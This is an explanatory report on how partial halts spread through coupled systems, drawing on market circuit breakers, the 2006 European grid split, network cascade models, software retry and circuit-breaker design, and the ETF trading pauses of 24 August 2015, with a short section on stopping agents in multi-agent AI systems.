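# Partial halts in interacting automated systems, with lessons from market circuit breakers and power grids

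## What a partial halt is and how it reaches the rest of a system

A partial halt stops one or more participants in a system while the rest continue. For example, a stock exchange may suspend trading in a single share, a grid operator may switch off a line, or a company that runs several AI programs together may shut one of them down. The halt can contain trouble or spread it, depending on how the participants rely on one another.

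On 6 May 2010, during a sharp fall in prices, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in one stock-index futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover, according to the official account quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*. On 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off one high-voltage line so that a cruise ship could travel down the river Ems to the North Sea. About half an hour later, after a further switching step, lines disconnected one after another and the grid of continental Europe split into three parts, according to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, the association of the grid's operators.

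The size of the stop does not explain the difference. The futures contract had the highest dollar volume of any American share-index product, while the power line was one of many, and E.ON Netz had switched it off several times in earlier years. The sequence of events also does not prove that the pause caused the recovery, and some individual shares kept falling after the futures price started to recover.

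A full halt stops every participant in a system at the same time. Whether a halt is full or partial depends on what counts as the system. *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, a guide from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, explains that when an American exchange pauses trading in one stock, every other US trading venue must observe the pause. The pause is a full halt for that stock but only a partial halt for the stock market.

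A coupling is any link through which a change in one participant alters what another can or will do. The limit may be physical, as when an overloaded power line cannot carry more power, or a choice, as when a nervous trader decides not to buy. Where couplings are tight, a halt may begin a cascade, a chain of failures or stops in which each causes more. A spillover is any effect of a halt on participants that were not themselves halted.

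A stopped participant is in a safe state when it harms neither itself nor those that depend on it. Stopping does not guarantee a safe state. A trading program that has stopped sending orders may still hold a large position that is losing value, and a disconnected power line is out of danger itself but shifts its current onto neighbouring lines.

### Markets

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. Mary Schapiro, then head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the main types to Congress five days after the 2010 crash, in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. A market order takes the best price available, however bad. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, so it may never trade. A stop-loss order becomes a market order to sell when the price falls to a chosen level, so a falling price can produce more selling. The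 exchange's computer keeps unfilled limit orders in a limit order book, ranked by price and then by time of arrival, and matches incoming orders against them.

Liquidity is the amount that people can buy or sell immediately near the current price. Much of it comes from market makers, traders who offer both to buy and to sell, hold what they buy for a short time and earn the gap between the two prices. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the European Union's securities regulator, describes that gap as payment for the risk that the other trader knows more and the risk that the price moves before the market maker can sell. Sudden jumps in price raise both risks, so liquidity tends to shrink just when sellers need it. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theory in which market makers keep too little capacity for a large burst of selling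 because it costs money to be in the market constantly. Buyers then appear only after the price has fallen far enough to compensate them for the risk. Some market makers have a formal duty to keep quoting prices, but many fast electronic firms have none and may leave at any time.

A share index such as the S&P 500 combines the prices of many shares into one number. An index fund holds the shares in an index, and an exchange-traded fund is a fund whose own shares trade all day like ordinary stock. An index future is a contract that settles in cash against the value of the index on a fixed date. The E-mini S&P 500, the contract that the Chicago exchange paused in 2010, is worth $50 for each index point, or $50,000 when the index is at 1,000.

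Arbitrage traders tie these prices together. If the future falls below the level that share prices imply, they buy the future and sell the shares until the gap closes. Schapiro noted that investors who think the whole market is too expensive often sell futures first, so much of the news about share prices shows up in futures before it reaches the shares. This link is useful on ordinary days, but it also carries a shock from one market to the other within moments.

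### Kinds of trading halt

A trading halt suspends continuous trading in a security or a whole market. Guillaumie and colleagues classify halts by their origin. A regulator may suspend a share over suspected insider trading or missing public information. A trading venue may stop because its computers have failed. A market circuit breaker stops or limits trading automatically when a price, or the change in a price, crosses a threshold. Some venues measure the change from a fixed point, such as the previous day's close, and others measure it from the latest trade. When a price breaches a threshold measured from a fixed point, it has usually drifted gradually over the day, for instance after company news. Thresholds measured from the latest trade tend to catch sudden price moves, including those caused by typing errors.

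Such a halt stops trading but lets other activity continue. During the Chicago pause of 2010, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. An auction then set a single reopening price from the accumulated orders. The exchange had designed this mechanism to keep stop-loss orders from triggering one another when the order book was thin.

In June 2010, American exchanges first adopted a rule for single shares that paused trading in a share for at least five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts convened by the two US market regulators, criticized the rule in *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011). The pause ran its full five minutes even if buyers had already come back, and in several cases a single mistaken trade had set it off.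 The committee wanted a price band to take effect before any pause. Trades could take place only within the band, and a share that reached the limit would leave it automatically once somebody offered a better price.

The SEC approved a rule of this kind in May 2012, and the exchanges began to apply it in April 2013. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an investor guide, explains that the band extends 5, 10 or 20 percent above and below the share's average price over the last five minutes for most shares, and further for very cheap ones. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The listing exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes when buy and sell orders are badly out of balance, according to FINRA.

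A price band can also work with little or no pausing. Overnight, futures on US share indices can still trade at their limit of 7 percent up or down, according to *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*, a guide from the Chicago exchange owner CME Group. The same contracts pause for two minutes if they move more than 3.5 percent within an hour.

A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares at once. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous close, and again if it falls 13 percent. Neither rule applies after 3:25 p.m. If the index falls 20 percent at any time, trading ends for the day.

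In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange had a slow mode. When a share's price moved far enough, a designated market maker manually looked for more buyers or sellers while rival exchanges kept trading that share at full speed. Schapiro reported that some people thought the slow mode had drawn in new buyers, while others thought it had only sent the orders elsewhere.

Finally, a trading firm can pause itself. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee noted that on the day of the 2010 crash, many computer-run strategies shut down until senior staff had reviewed the situation and reset them by hand. This is a self-protective stop, which a participant makes to limit its own risk, without regard to the others. Unlike an exchange, a firm does not announce its halt, so other traders notice only that there are fewer orders in the book.

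### Power grids

Supply and demand on a grid must balance at every moment, because lines and transformers store almost no energy. Continental Europe's grid runs on alternating current at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and its large generators turn in step. When demand exceeds supply, the generators lose rotational energy and slow down, which lowers the frequency. A surplus speeds them up and raises it. Frequency therefore shows whether the whole connected grid is in balance, and in normal operation it is practically the same in Portugal as in Poland. Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure that drives current along a line, differs from place to place. It falls where the lines carry too much power or where no nearby generator can maintain it.

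When an operator takes a line out of service, its power shifts at once to other routes, in proportions set by physics. Whether those routes can carry the extra power depends on headroom, the spare capacity of the participants that keep running. European operators follow a planning rule, the N-1 criterion, which requires enough headroom for the rest of the grid to survive any single probable loss without a cascade. Each operator checks the rule for its own area. The system UCTE described in its account of 2006 spanned 23 countries and supplied about 450 million people.

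Protective relays protect individual pieces of equipment. A relay measures the current and voltage at one end of a line and, past a preset limit, signals a switch to disconnect the line, which is called tripping. One common type, the distance relay, in effect divides voltage by current. A low result normally indicates a short circuit nearby. But heavy load combined with sagging voltage also gives a low result, so the relay can disconnect a line that is overloaded but not faulty. This is also a self-protective stop, which protects the line but shifts its power onto neighbouring lines.

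If supply falls short, operators resort to load shedding, refusing or disconnecting some demand so that they can serve the rest. Under the European practice of 2006, automatic equipment disconnected the pumps of storage plants when the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz and began to cut off customers in steps near 49 hertz. Part of a grid can also separate from the rest and run on its own, which engineers call islanding. Each island must then balance its supply and demand with the generators inside it. In controlled islanding, operators deliberately separate part of the grid along a boundary they have chosen.

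### Groups of AI agents

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that developers put around the model. Tools are outside programs that the agent can operate, for instance to query a database or run code. Memory carries over information from earlier steps, and is often only the text the model can take in at one time. Many agents work in a loop in which the model produces a plan, the software carries out an action, and the result goes back to the model as new input.

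In a common arrangement, an orchestrator, which is itself a program or an agent, assigns tasks to other agents and collects their results. These agents generally cannot see the whole job. If one of them stops, the orchestrator is missing a result. If the orchestrator stops, every agent below it stops receiving tasks and has nowhere to send its results. Other groups have no orchestrator. A company might have one agent that registers new employees, another that opens their computer accounts and a third that sets up their pay, each working in its own department and messaging the others when their tasks overlap. In some of these groups, agents find and contact one another while they run. Unlike a grid operator, who has a map of the lines, the person who shuts down such an agent may not have a complete list of what depends on it.

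Agents that share memory can also affect each other without sending messages. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) recommends a common store of past plans and decisions so that all agents work from the same information. When one agent is stopped, whatever it wrote to the store stays there, finished or not, and the other agents keep reading it.

Reid and colleagues argue that testing each agent alone cannot establish that the group is safe, because an agent typically accepts another's faulty output and builds on it. Xing and Lin compare such chains of errors with cascading failures in power grids. They discuss remedies that include signals that halt agents automatically and a rollback to an earlier safe state, but they present both as open research problems.

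### Three devices with one name

The term "circuit breaker" means something different in each of the three fields. An electrical circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt a current; on a transmission line, it opens when a relay signals it to. A market circuit breaker is one of the kinds of price rule described above. A software circuit breaker sits between a program and a service it calls. After too many failed calls, it blocks further ones for a while and returns an error immediately, then lets a few through to test whether the service has recovered.

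All of these mechanisms automatically stop or limit something when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The electrical and software devices break a connection, while a market circuit breaker stops an activity and leaves the connections in place. For example, an index fund still holds a paused share, and the fund's price must still reflect an estimate of what that share is worth.

### Four routes from a halt to everyone else

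A partial halt can reach participants that nobody stopped in four ways.

1. Load moves: the work, current or orders that the stopped participant was handling shift to the others, which may lack the headroom.
2. A signal disappears: others relied on a price, a measurement or a message from the stopped participant, and must now wait or guess.
3. Expectation changes behaviour: participants who see a halt coming act before it arrives, and if their rush speeds activity towards the threshold, the result is a magnet effect.
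4. Obligations remain unfinished: the stopped participant leaves in-flight work, actions begun but not completed, on which others were counting.

Many participants may also stop at once because they watch the same quantity and have set similar limits, without any of them causing the others to stop.

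## How stopping one part overloads the others

When a participant stops and its load moves to the others, the headroom they need is easy to calculate if they are alike and share the load evenly.

### The headroom formula

Suppose that n identical participants each carry a load L and can carry at most C. If k of them stop and the total load stays the same, each of the remaining n − k must carry nL/(n − k). This is safe only if it is no more than C, which means that

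L/C ≤ (n − k)/n

In words, the share of its capacity that each participant normally uses must not exceed the share of participants that keep running.

With five participants and one stopped, the limit is 4/5, or 80 percent of capacity. If all five normally run at exactly 80 percent, the remaining four can carry the load by running at 100 percent, but they cannot take any further rise in demand. If all five normally run at 82 percent, the remaining four need 102.5 percent of their capacity. If one of them then fails from overload, the last three need about 137 percent, and if another fails, the last two need 205 percent.

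Load shedding can stop this cascade, but operators have to refuse more demand after each failure. Refusing about 2.4 percent is enough while four participants are running, but operators have to refuse about 27 percent once only three are left.

Larger groups need proportionally less spare capacity. Two participants that must each be able to replace the other can run at only 50 percent of capacity, whereas ten that must survive the loss of one can run at 90 percent. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior*, a guide for Amazon's cloud-computing customers, likewise says that a service spread over more zones, which are separate groups of data centres, needs less extra computing capacity.

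In a larger group, however, two participants are more likely to be out of action at once. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large online services, gives an example in which each cluster of servers fails above 5,000 requests a second and demand peaks at 19,000. Four clusters could carry the peak, so the service needs about six to have two spares. At the peak, each of the six runs at about 63 percent of capacity, just under the formula's limit of 67 percent.

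The formula assumes that an overloaded participant keeps working at full capacity, but overloaded computers often fall below it. In another of Google's examples, one cluster handles 1,000 requests a second until a second cluster fails and the first starts receiving 1,200. The first cluster's servers run out of memory or processing time and begin to crash, and they complete well below 1,000 requests a second.

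This loss of capacity also makes a collapse hard to reverse. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. Cutting demand to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because by then most of the servers are down or restarting. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, demand has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can recover.

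### Why location matters in a network

The formula also assumes that the remaining participants share the extra load equally. In a network, load can move only along existing links, so some participants may receive far more of it than others.

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, built a simple model of this. The network consists of nodes, such as power stations or internet routers, joined by links. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of power or information, which travels along the shortest path between them. The load on a node is the number of shortest paths that pass through it, and its capacity is

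C = (1 + a)L

where L is the node's load when the whole network is working. The tolerance, a, is the node's headroom as a fraction of that normal load. A tolerance of 0.25 is the same as running at 80 percent of capacity.

The simulation removes one node and recalculates all the shortest paths. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails permanently, which shifts the paths again. This repeats until no node is overloaded. Motter and Lai then compared the largest connected group of nodes that remained with the largest one before the removal.

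Stopping either of two nodes with the same load can have different effects, depending on where the nodes are in the network. Suppose that nodes A and B each carry 100 paths and that the tolerance is 0.5, so every node can carry 50% more than its normal load. Node A has four parallel neighbours, which also carry 100 paths each. If A stops, each neighbour takes on 25 more and carries 125, within its capacity of 150. The only way around node B is through a quiet node that normally carries 20 paths and has a capacity of 30. If B stops, that node's load rises to 120 and it fails, which starts a cascade.

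Motter and Lai first tested artificial networks of about 5,000 nodes, in which a few nodes had very many links. With a tolerance of 0.2, removing a single heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Removing a node at random usually did little harm. When every node had exactly three links, no cascade followed even at a tolerance of 0.05.

They then used a map of the western United States power grid, which had 4,941 nodes. Removing one node with a high load reduced the largest connected group to less than half its original size, even at a tolerance of 1. At that tolerance every node normally runs at half its capacity, which under the headroom formula would be enough to survive the loss of half the participants. Removing a random node, or one with the most links, did not cause a large cascade. All nodes in the model send and receive the same amount, so a node's load depends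 only on its position between the others.

Stopping one part may also overload distant parts. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the model to lines instead of nodes, with a tolerance of 0.5. In its example, the overloaded lines are far from the failed line, so an operator who watches only neighbouring equipment would miss them.

The model is much simpler than a real grid, where electricity spreads over all available routes instead of taking the shortest one, and human operators can intervene. It is therefore better at showing which kinds of location are dangerous than at predicting a particular blackout. *Limits of Predictability of Cascading Overload Failures in Spatially-Embedded Networks* (2017) applies the same capacity rule to a real network, the European grid of 2002. Nodes in that grid had fewer than three lines on average, so the load of a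 stopped node had few other routes to take.

### The European grid split of 4 November 2006

Four years later, a planned stop on that grid started a real cascade. The most detailed account comes from UCTE, whose investigators relied on data from the grid operators and did not audit them.

In September 2006 a shipyard asked E.ON Netz to switch off the line over the Ems at 1 a.m. on 5 November so that the cruise ship Norwegian Pearl could pass. E.ON Netz calculated that its grid would still survive any single further loss, as the N-1 criterion requires. Two neighbouring operators, RWE TSO in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, found that their grids would be heavily loaded but secure. E.ON Netz and TenneT agreed to reduce the capacity available for trade across their border by 350 megawatts (MW) during the work.

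On 3 November the shipyard asked to bring the work forward by three hours, to 10 p.m. on 4 November. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed, but did not tell its neighbours until 7 p.m. on the 4th. By then the rules for trading capacity no longer allowed the planned reduction. UCTE gives two accounts of how E.ON Netz checked the new time. In one, a new analysis found no problem, while in the other, staff only made an estimate from experience.

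At about 9:30 p.m. E.ON Netz again relied on an estimate instead of calculating whether the grid could survive another loss once the Ems line was off. RWE TSO ran a calculation, but it left out possible failures inside E.ON Netz's grid.

E.ON Netz switched off the line's two circuits at 9:38 and 9:39 p.m. This added more than 600 MW to the flow on the line from Landesbergen, in E.ON Netz's grid, to Wehrendorf, in RWE TSO's. The relay at the Landesbergen end would disconnect that line at 3,000 amperes, but the one at the Wehrendorf end would do so at 2,100. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know about the lower limit. RWE TSO said the companies had exchanged these settings years earlier, and UCTE adds that RWE TSO mentioned them by telephone that evening.

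UCTE later simulated the grid's state just after the switching. If either of two other lines had then failed, the current at Wehrendorf would have passed 2,100 amperes and the relay would have tripped the line at once. The grid had therefore stopped meeting the N-1 criterion half an hour before anything failed.

Shortly after 10 p.m., as power plants and traders moved to new schedules, the flow on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line rose by about 130 MW more. RWE TSO called at 10:08 to ask for urgent action. E.ON Netz's dispatchers decided to join two busbars, the conductors that connect lines inside a substation, at Landesbergen. They expected this to lower the current by about 80 amperes but did not calculate the effect. The current rose by 67 amperes instead, and two seconds later the relay at Wehrendorf tripped the line.

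The load moved to other lines, which tripped in turn. The cascade ran south through Germany and Austria and reached Croatia and Hungary in about 16 seconds. The first lines tripped because they carried too much current. Towards the end, voltage dropped so sharply that relays disconnected the remaining links between the areas. *MILP formulation for controlled islanding of power networks* (Trodden, Bukhsh and colleagues, 2013) describes the split as uncontrollable, unlike the deliberate separations it studies.

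The split left each area with a different problem:

| Area | Imbalance after the split | Frequency (normally 50 hertz) | Customers disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | Shortage of 8,940 MW | Fell to about 49 hertz | About 17,000 MW of demand |
| North-east | Surplus of more than 10,000 MW | Rose to about 51.4 hertz | None needed to correct the surplus |
| South-east | Shortage of about 770 MW | Fell to about 49.8 hertz | None |

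The western shortage was initially only about 5 percent of the area's generation. It more than doubled because many small generators, including wind turbines, had protection that disconnected them when the frequency fell to about 49.5 hertz, which removed another 10,900 MW. UCTE attributes about 9,000 MW of the load shedding to the split itself and the rest to the loss of generators. Automatic equipment also switched off storage pumps that were using about 1,600 MW. More than 15 million households lost power. Countries disconnected between 3 percent of demand, in the Netherlands, and 19 percent, in Portugal, partly because they had chosen different settings.

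In the north-east, wind turbines at first helped reduce the surplus by shutting themselves down. Minutes later they reconnected automatically, while operators elsewhere were trying to cut generation. The extra power flowed from northern Germany into Poland and the Czech Republic and loaded one Czech line to 140 percent of its limit. UCTE considered a further split a real danger at that point. Polish and Czech power plants offset more than half of the original surplus by reducing their output.

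Western operators started about 16,800 MW of generation, mainly hydroelectric, and restored normal frequency by about 10:25 p.m. Seven attempts to reconnect the west to the north-east failed, most of them made while the two frequencies were still too far apart. An attempt at 10:47 succeeded on a shorter line, closer to the western power plants. The south-east rejoined two minutes later, and conditions were normal in every country within two hours of the split.

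UCTE blames the missed N-1 check and poor coordination between the operators. RWE TSO and TenneT had each confirmed that their own grid could cope, but nobody had tested the combined effect of the Ems line outage and a second failure in E.ON Netz's grid. UCTE does not treat the hurried switching at Landesbergen as a cause, because the grid was already insecure.

### How software multiplies load

Stopping a power line shifts its load to other lines without increasing demand for electricity, but stopping a software service can increase the number of requests, because programs often repeat failed calls.

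For a single program, retrying makes sense. Ghadge (2024), in *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems*, describes a service that fails one call in 100. If callers retry once after each failure, they see only one failure in 10,000. This holds only if the two attempts fail independently. When a service has stopped or is overloaded, the second attempt will probably fail too, and it adds to the load.

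An example from Google shows how quickly retries can add to an overload. A server can handle 10,000 requests a second but receives 10,100, so it rejects 100. A second later, callers retry those 100 and send another 10,100 new requests, so the server receives 10,200 and rejects 200. The number of rejected requests keeps growing by 100 each second, although new requests stay at 10,100 a second.

Retries multiply when services call one another in layers. If each of n layers makes up to k attempts for every request it receives, a single user action can send up to kⁿ requests to the service at the bottom. In Google's example, three layers each make one original attempt and three retries, so a database can receive 4³ = 64 requests. The number of requests reaches this maximum only if every attempt fails, as happens when the database has stopped.

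Nextpoint's summary of advice from Amazon gives a figure of 243 requests for five layers with three retries each. That figure is correct if each layer makes three attempts in total, but three retries after an original attempt would allow up to 1,024 requests.

Even without retries, waiting for a stopped service can use up the capacity of the programs that call it. Google describes a group of servers with 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time. The servers receive 1,000 requests a second and normally finish each in a tenth of a second, so only about 100 threads are busy. Then some stored data becomes unavailable, and 5 percent of requests never finish. If each of these holds a thread for 100 seconds before timing out, they need 5,000 threads. The servers run out of threads, and about 80 percent of all requests fail.

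The same problem can affect an AI agent that calls many tools at once. tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent whose calls all count against one user's limit. The first few calls use up the limit, and the agent then spends the rest of the session on retries that the limit also blocks. The post gives no data on how often this happens.

The simplest remedy is to retry in only one layer. In Google's three-layer example, this would cut the maximum from 64 requests to four. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) recommends at most one retry in lower layers, so that the layers above can decide whether to try again. It also recommends waiting longer after each failure and varying the wait at random, so that many callers don't retry at once. Google suggests limiting each program's total retries, for example to 60 a minute, and letting requests fail without a retry once the program reaches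 that limit.

### The software circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker goes further and blocks first attempts as well as retries. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), which credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing the idea, describes three states. The names come from electrical circuits, so "closed" means that calls can pass. A closed breaker counts failures and resets the count after each success. In the article's example, five failures in a row open the breaker, and calls then fail immediately. After a waiting period, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. It closes if the call succeeds and otherwise starts the wait again.

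This frees callers from long waits and reduces load on the service while it recovers, but it does not automatically stop retries higher up. If the layer directly above Google's stopped database has an open breaker, the database receives no requests, but the two layers above can still send that layer 16. Google therefore recommends a distinct error code for overload, so that callers do not retry.

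In the example where 5 percent of requests never finish, a breaker set to open after five failures in a row would rarely do so, because successful requests would keep resetting the count. If it did open, it would also block the 95 percent of requests that still worked. A separate breaker for requests that need the unavailable data would avoid both problems.

An open breaker is a partial halt, so callers need a fallback for the missing result. *Circuit Breaker* suggests queuing a card payment for later or showing slightly old data. A caller without a fallback fails too. Programs that depend on that caller may then open their own breakers, even though most of the services involved are healthy.

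A fallback can also move the overload elsewhere. If every caller switches to the same backup service, that service needs enough spare capacity for all of them. Fallback code runs so rarely that faults in it can go unnoticed. Google advises engineers to regularly run a few servers close to overload to check whether the emergency behaviour works.

According to Nextpoint, Amazon prefers to limit retries with a token bucket, because circuit breakers switch between distinct modes and are hard to test. A program can retry freely while it has tokens left, and after that only at a fixed rate. This avoids a sudden change from normal service to none. But the token bucket limits only retries, so callers still send every first attempt to the stopped service and wait for that attempt to fail.

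## What happens to other securities when one stops trading

When a share stops trading, traders no longer have a current price for it. Many of them use that price to set prices for other securities, so the halt can disrupt trading in securities that are still trading, even if no orders move to them.

### How a missing price affects other traders

Suppose one share in an exchange-traded fund represents half a share in company A and half a share in company B, and all three closed at $100 on Friday. On Monday A trades at $92, but B has not opened. The holdings behind each fund share are worth $92 if B has also fallen to $92, and $96 if B has lost nothing. A market maker who normally quotes buying and selling prices a few cents apart now has to allow for a $4 range in the value of those holdings.

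The market maker can guess B's value and guard against a bad guess by buying the fund only below $92 and selling it only above $96. It can also withdraw until B opens. Both choices reduce the fund's liquidity. The market maker might also estimate B's value from something that still trades, such as an index future, but this works only if that price is available and reliable.

An index provider faces the same difficulty. If it uses each share's last price, an index of A and B stands at 96, down 4 percent, although each company may have lost 8 percent.

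A halt can also prevent traders from hedging, which means taking a second position that offsets the risk of the first. A market maker who buys the fund would usually sell A and B, or an index future, at about the same time. If those markets are closed, the market maker bears the risk of a further fall in price until it can resell the fund. A trader may therefore refuse to trade a security even when they know exactly what it is worth.

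Cespa and Foucault (2014), in *Illiquidity Contagion and Liquidity Crashes*, model how the loss of a price signal can reinforce itself. Dealers in each of two securities learn from the other's price. If the first security becomes harder to trade, its price becomes a poorer guide, and dealers in the second take less risk. This makes the second price a poorer guide too, so dealers in the first take even less risk. In the model, a small drop in liquidity can grow into a very large one.

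In theory, however, the effect can go in either direction. *Learning from prices, liquidity spillovers, and endogenous market segmentation* (Foucault and Cespa, 2012) finds that liquidity in two securities falls together only if enough dealers watch both prices. If few do, a loss of liquidity in one can improve liquidity in the other.

Forced sales by mutual funds provide some evidence that traders learn from prices in this way. When funds have to sell a share quickly, its price tends to fall and later recover. *Price and Liquidity Spillovers during Fire Sale Episodes* reports that the shares of economically similar companies also fall and recover, by about a fifth as much, and become less liquid. Neither shared funding problems nor hedging by market makers explains these effects. This evidence applies only indirectly to halts, which remove a price instead of distorting it.

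### 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after prices had been falling in the US and abroad. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the summary of an SEC staff research note reconstructing the morning.

At 9:25 a.m., the E-mini future had fallen to its limit, which was then 5 percent below Friday's close, and trading in it paused until the stock exchanges opened at 9:30. Traders therefore lost one of their main guides to opening prices in the last five minutes before the open.

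Nasdaq opened its shares electronically at 9:30. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, took longer. It had opened 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86 percent by 9:45. Other venues were already trading the delayed shares, so traders had some prices to go by, but not the opening price from the main exchange.

Many investors were selling at almost any price. In the first minutes, trading volume in exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-traded funds, was more than five times its usual level. The number of shares offered or sought near the best price was over 90 percent lower than at a normal opening. SPY, the largest fund that follows the S&P 500, fell to 7.8 percent below Friday's close by 9:35. Five minutes later it was above its opening price.

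The price-band rule for single securities paused trading 1,278 times that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. About 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no pauses. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that Mary Jo White, then head of the SEC, said some products had traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings.

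Arbitrage traders would normally remove such a discount by buying the fund and selling its holdings, but that morning they could not be sure what the holdings were worth. Selling them was also harder, because a separate rule limits short sales (sales of borrowed shares) after a steep fall. That day the rule took effect for more than 2,000 securities, including 108 companies in the S&P 500, according to the SEC note that Hedge Fund Alpha summarizes. Narrow limits on reopening prices after a pause at NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists many of the funds, also slowed the funds' recovery, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

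The late openings also affected the market-wide circuit breaker, which depends on the S&P 500 index. The index provider generally takes a share's price only from its main exchange, so the index used Friday's closing price for each NYSE share that had not yet opened. The published index fell by only 5.2 percent, while the holdings of SPY, valued at current trade prices, fell by 8 percent. A fall of 7 percent triggers the first market-wide halt, so an index based on current trades would probably have halted trading in all shares.

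### Why some funds paused and others did not

Missing share prices cannot explain the whole episode. PowerShares QQQ, a fund that tracks Nasdaq's largest companies, was also extremely volatile, although every Nasdaq share had opened on schedule.

Three funds that hold the same S&P 500 shares traded very differently. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), carried out by a consulting firm, found that SPY and VOO, a Vanguard fund, stayed fairly close to the E-mini price. Their spreads, the gaps between the best buying and selling prices, were about six times wider than normal. IVV, an iShares fund, paused twice, and between the pauses its spread exceeded 250 times the normal level. Market makers in all three funds were missing the same share prices, so something else must have made IVV's spread so much wider.

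Orders to trade the funds are one possibility. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) looked for characteristics that separated the funds that paused from those that did not. Of 1,569 exchange-traded funds, 302 paused at least once. Gerig and Murphy excluded funds with unusual price bands or too little trading data, which left 231 that had paused and 695 that had not. They ranked all 926 funds on several measures and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter.

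The strongest predictor of a pause was how closely a fund's daily returns had followed the S&P 500 over the previous 40 trading days. Funds in the top quarter on this measure were 21 times more likely to pause than those in the bottom quarter. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times more likely to pause than those with the smallest, and funds with the largest drops in liquidity were five times more likely. A fund's size and its usual volatility did not predict pauses.

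Correlation with the index still predicted pauses after Gerig and Murphy accounted for volume and liquidity. This fits the lost-signal explanation, since funds that follow US shares depend most on US share prices. But an investor who wants to get out of US shares quickly would also sell these funds first, and the data do not separate the two explanations. The results were the same with broader or narrower US indices, so they were not due to anything peculiar to the S&P 500 companies.

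For 20 very similar US share funds, a statistical model using four measures perfectly separated those that paused from those that did not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because such a model can often separate 20 cases after the event.

Frequent trading seems to have protected some funds from pauses. In the SEC analysis of 462 funds with listed options, only one of the 48 most heavily traded funds paused, compared with 66 of the 287 least traded. Gerig and Murphy found no consistent link between pauses and the dollar value of a fund's usual daily trading, but they did find fewer pauses among funds where a large fraction of the shares changed hands each day.

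When a fund paused, its options paused too. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, so its value depends on the price of that thing. Even outside the pauses, options on these funds went longer without firm quotes than options on other funds. When IVV options were trading, their spreads were similar to those on SPY and VOO options, even though IVV's own spread was far wider. Option dealers could use the future or the other two funds to estimate what IVV was worth.

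### Finding a fair comparison for a halt

On 24 August prices were falling across the market, so it is hard to separate the effects of the halts from what would have happened anyway. A good test needs to compare halts with cases in which a share moved just as sharply but kept trading.

Many researchers use near-halts as a comparison group. If an exchange halts a share after a 10 percent move, they compare halted shares with shares that moved by at least 9 percent but never reached 10. The comparison group therefore contains only shares whose moves stopped short of 10 percent, while a halted share might have gone on to lose 15 percent if trading had continued. This makes halts look harmful even if they have no effect.

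Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018), in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, tested an imaginary limit of 7 percent, a move at which the London Stock Exchange did not halt trading. They compared shares that crossed it with shares that reached 6 percent and turned back. Volatility and trading volume were significantly higher after a share crossed the imaginary limit, so a researcher who mistook it for a real one would have wrongly attributed the increase to a halt.

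To reduce the problem, Brugler and colleagues measured what happened during each halt and near-halt to every share except the one that caused it. Their data covered about 600 London shares in July and August 2011 and included 169 halts and 135 near-halts. In London a halt lasted about five minutes and ended in an auction, and for most shares it followed a move of 10 percent from the last auction price. The researchers matched each halt with the five near-halts closest to it in date and time of day, then compared the next 15 minutes. Time of day matters because halts tended to come earlier in the day than near-halts, and trading conditions change over the day.

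Volatility in the other shares was about 7 percent lower after a halt than after a near-halt, and their spreads were about 1 percent narrower. Neither trading volume nor returns changed significantly.

Volatility fell by about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely a quantity varies) when both the fall and the standard deviation are measured on a logarithmic scale. Brugler and colleagues overstate the fall as half a standard deviation because they divided the change on the logarithmic scale by the standard deviation on the ordinary scale.

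The result is also only just statistically significant, and a second method gave slightly weaker evidence. The other shares were already about 3 percent less volatile in the 15 minutes before halts than in the 15 minutes before near-halts. That difference may be due to chance, but whatever caused it may also explain some of the later 7 percent difference.

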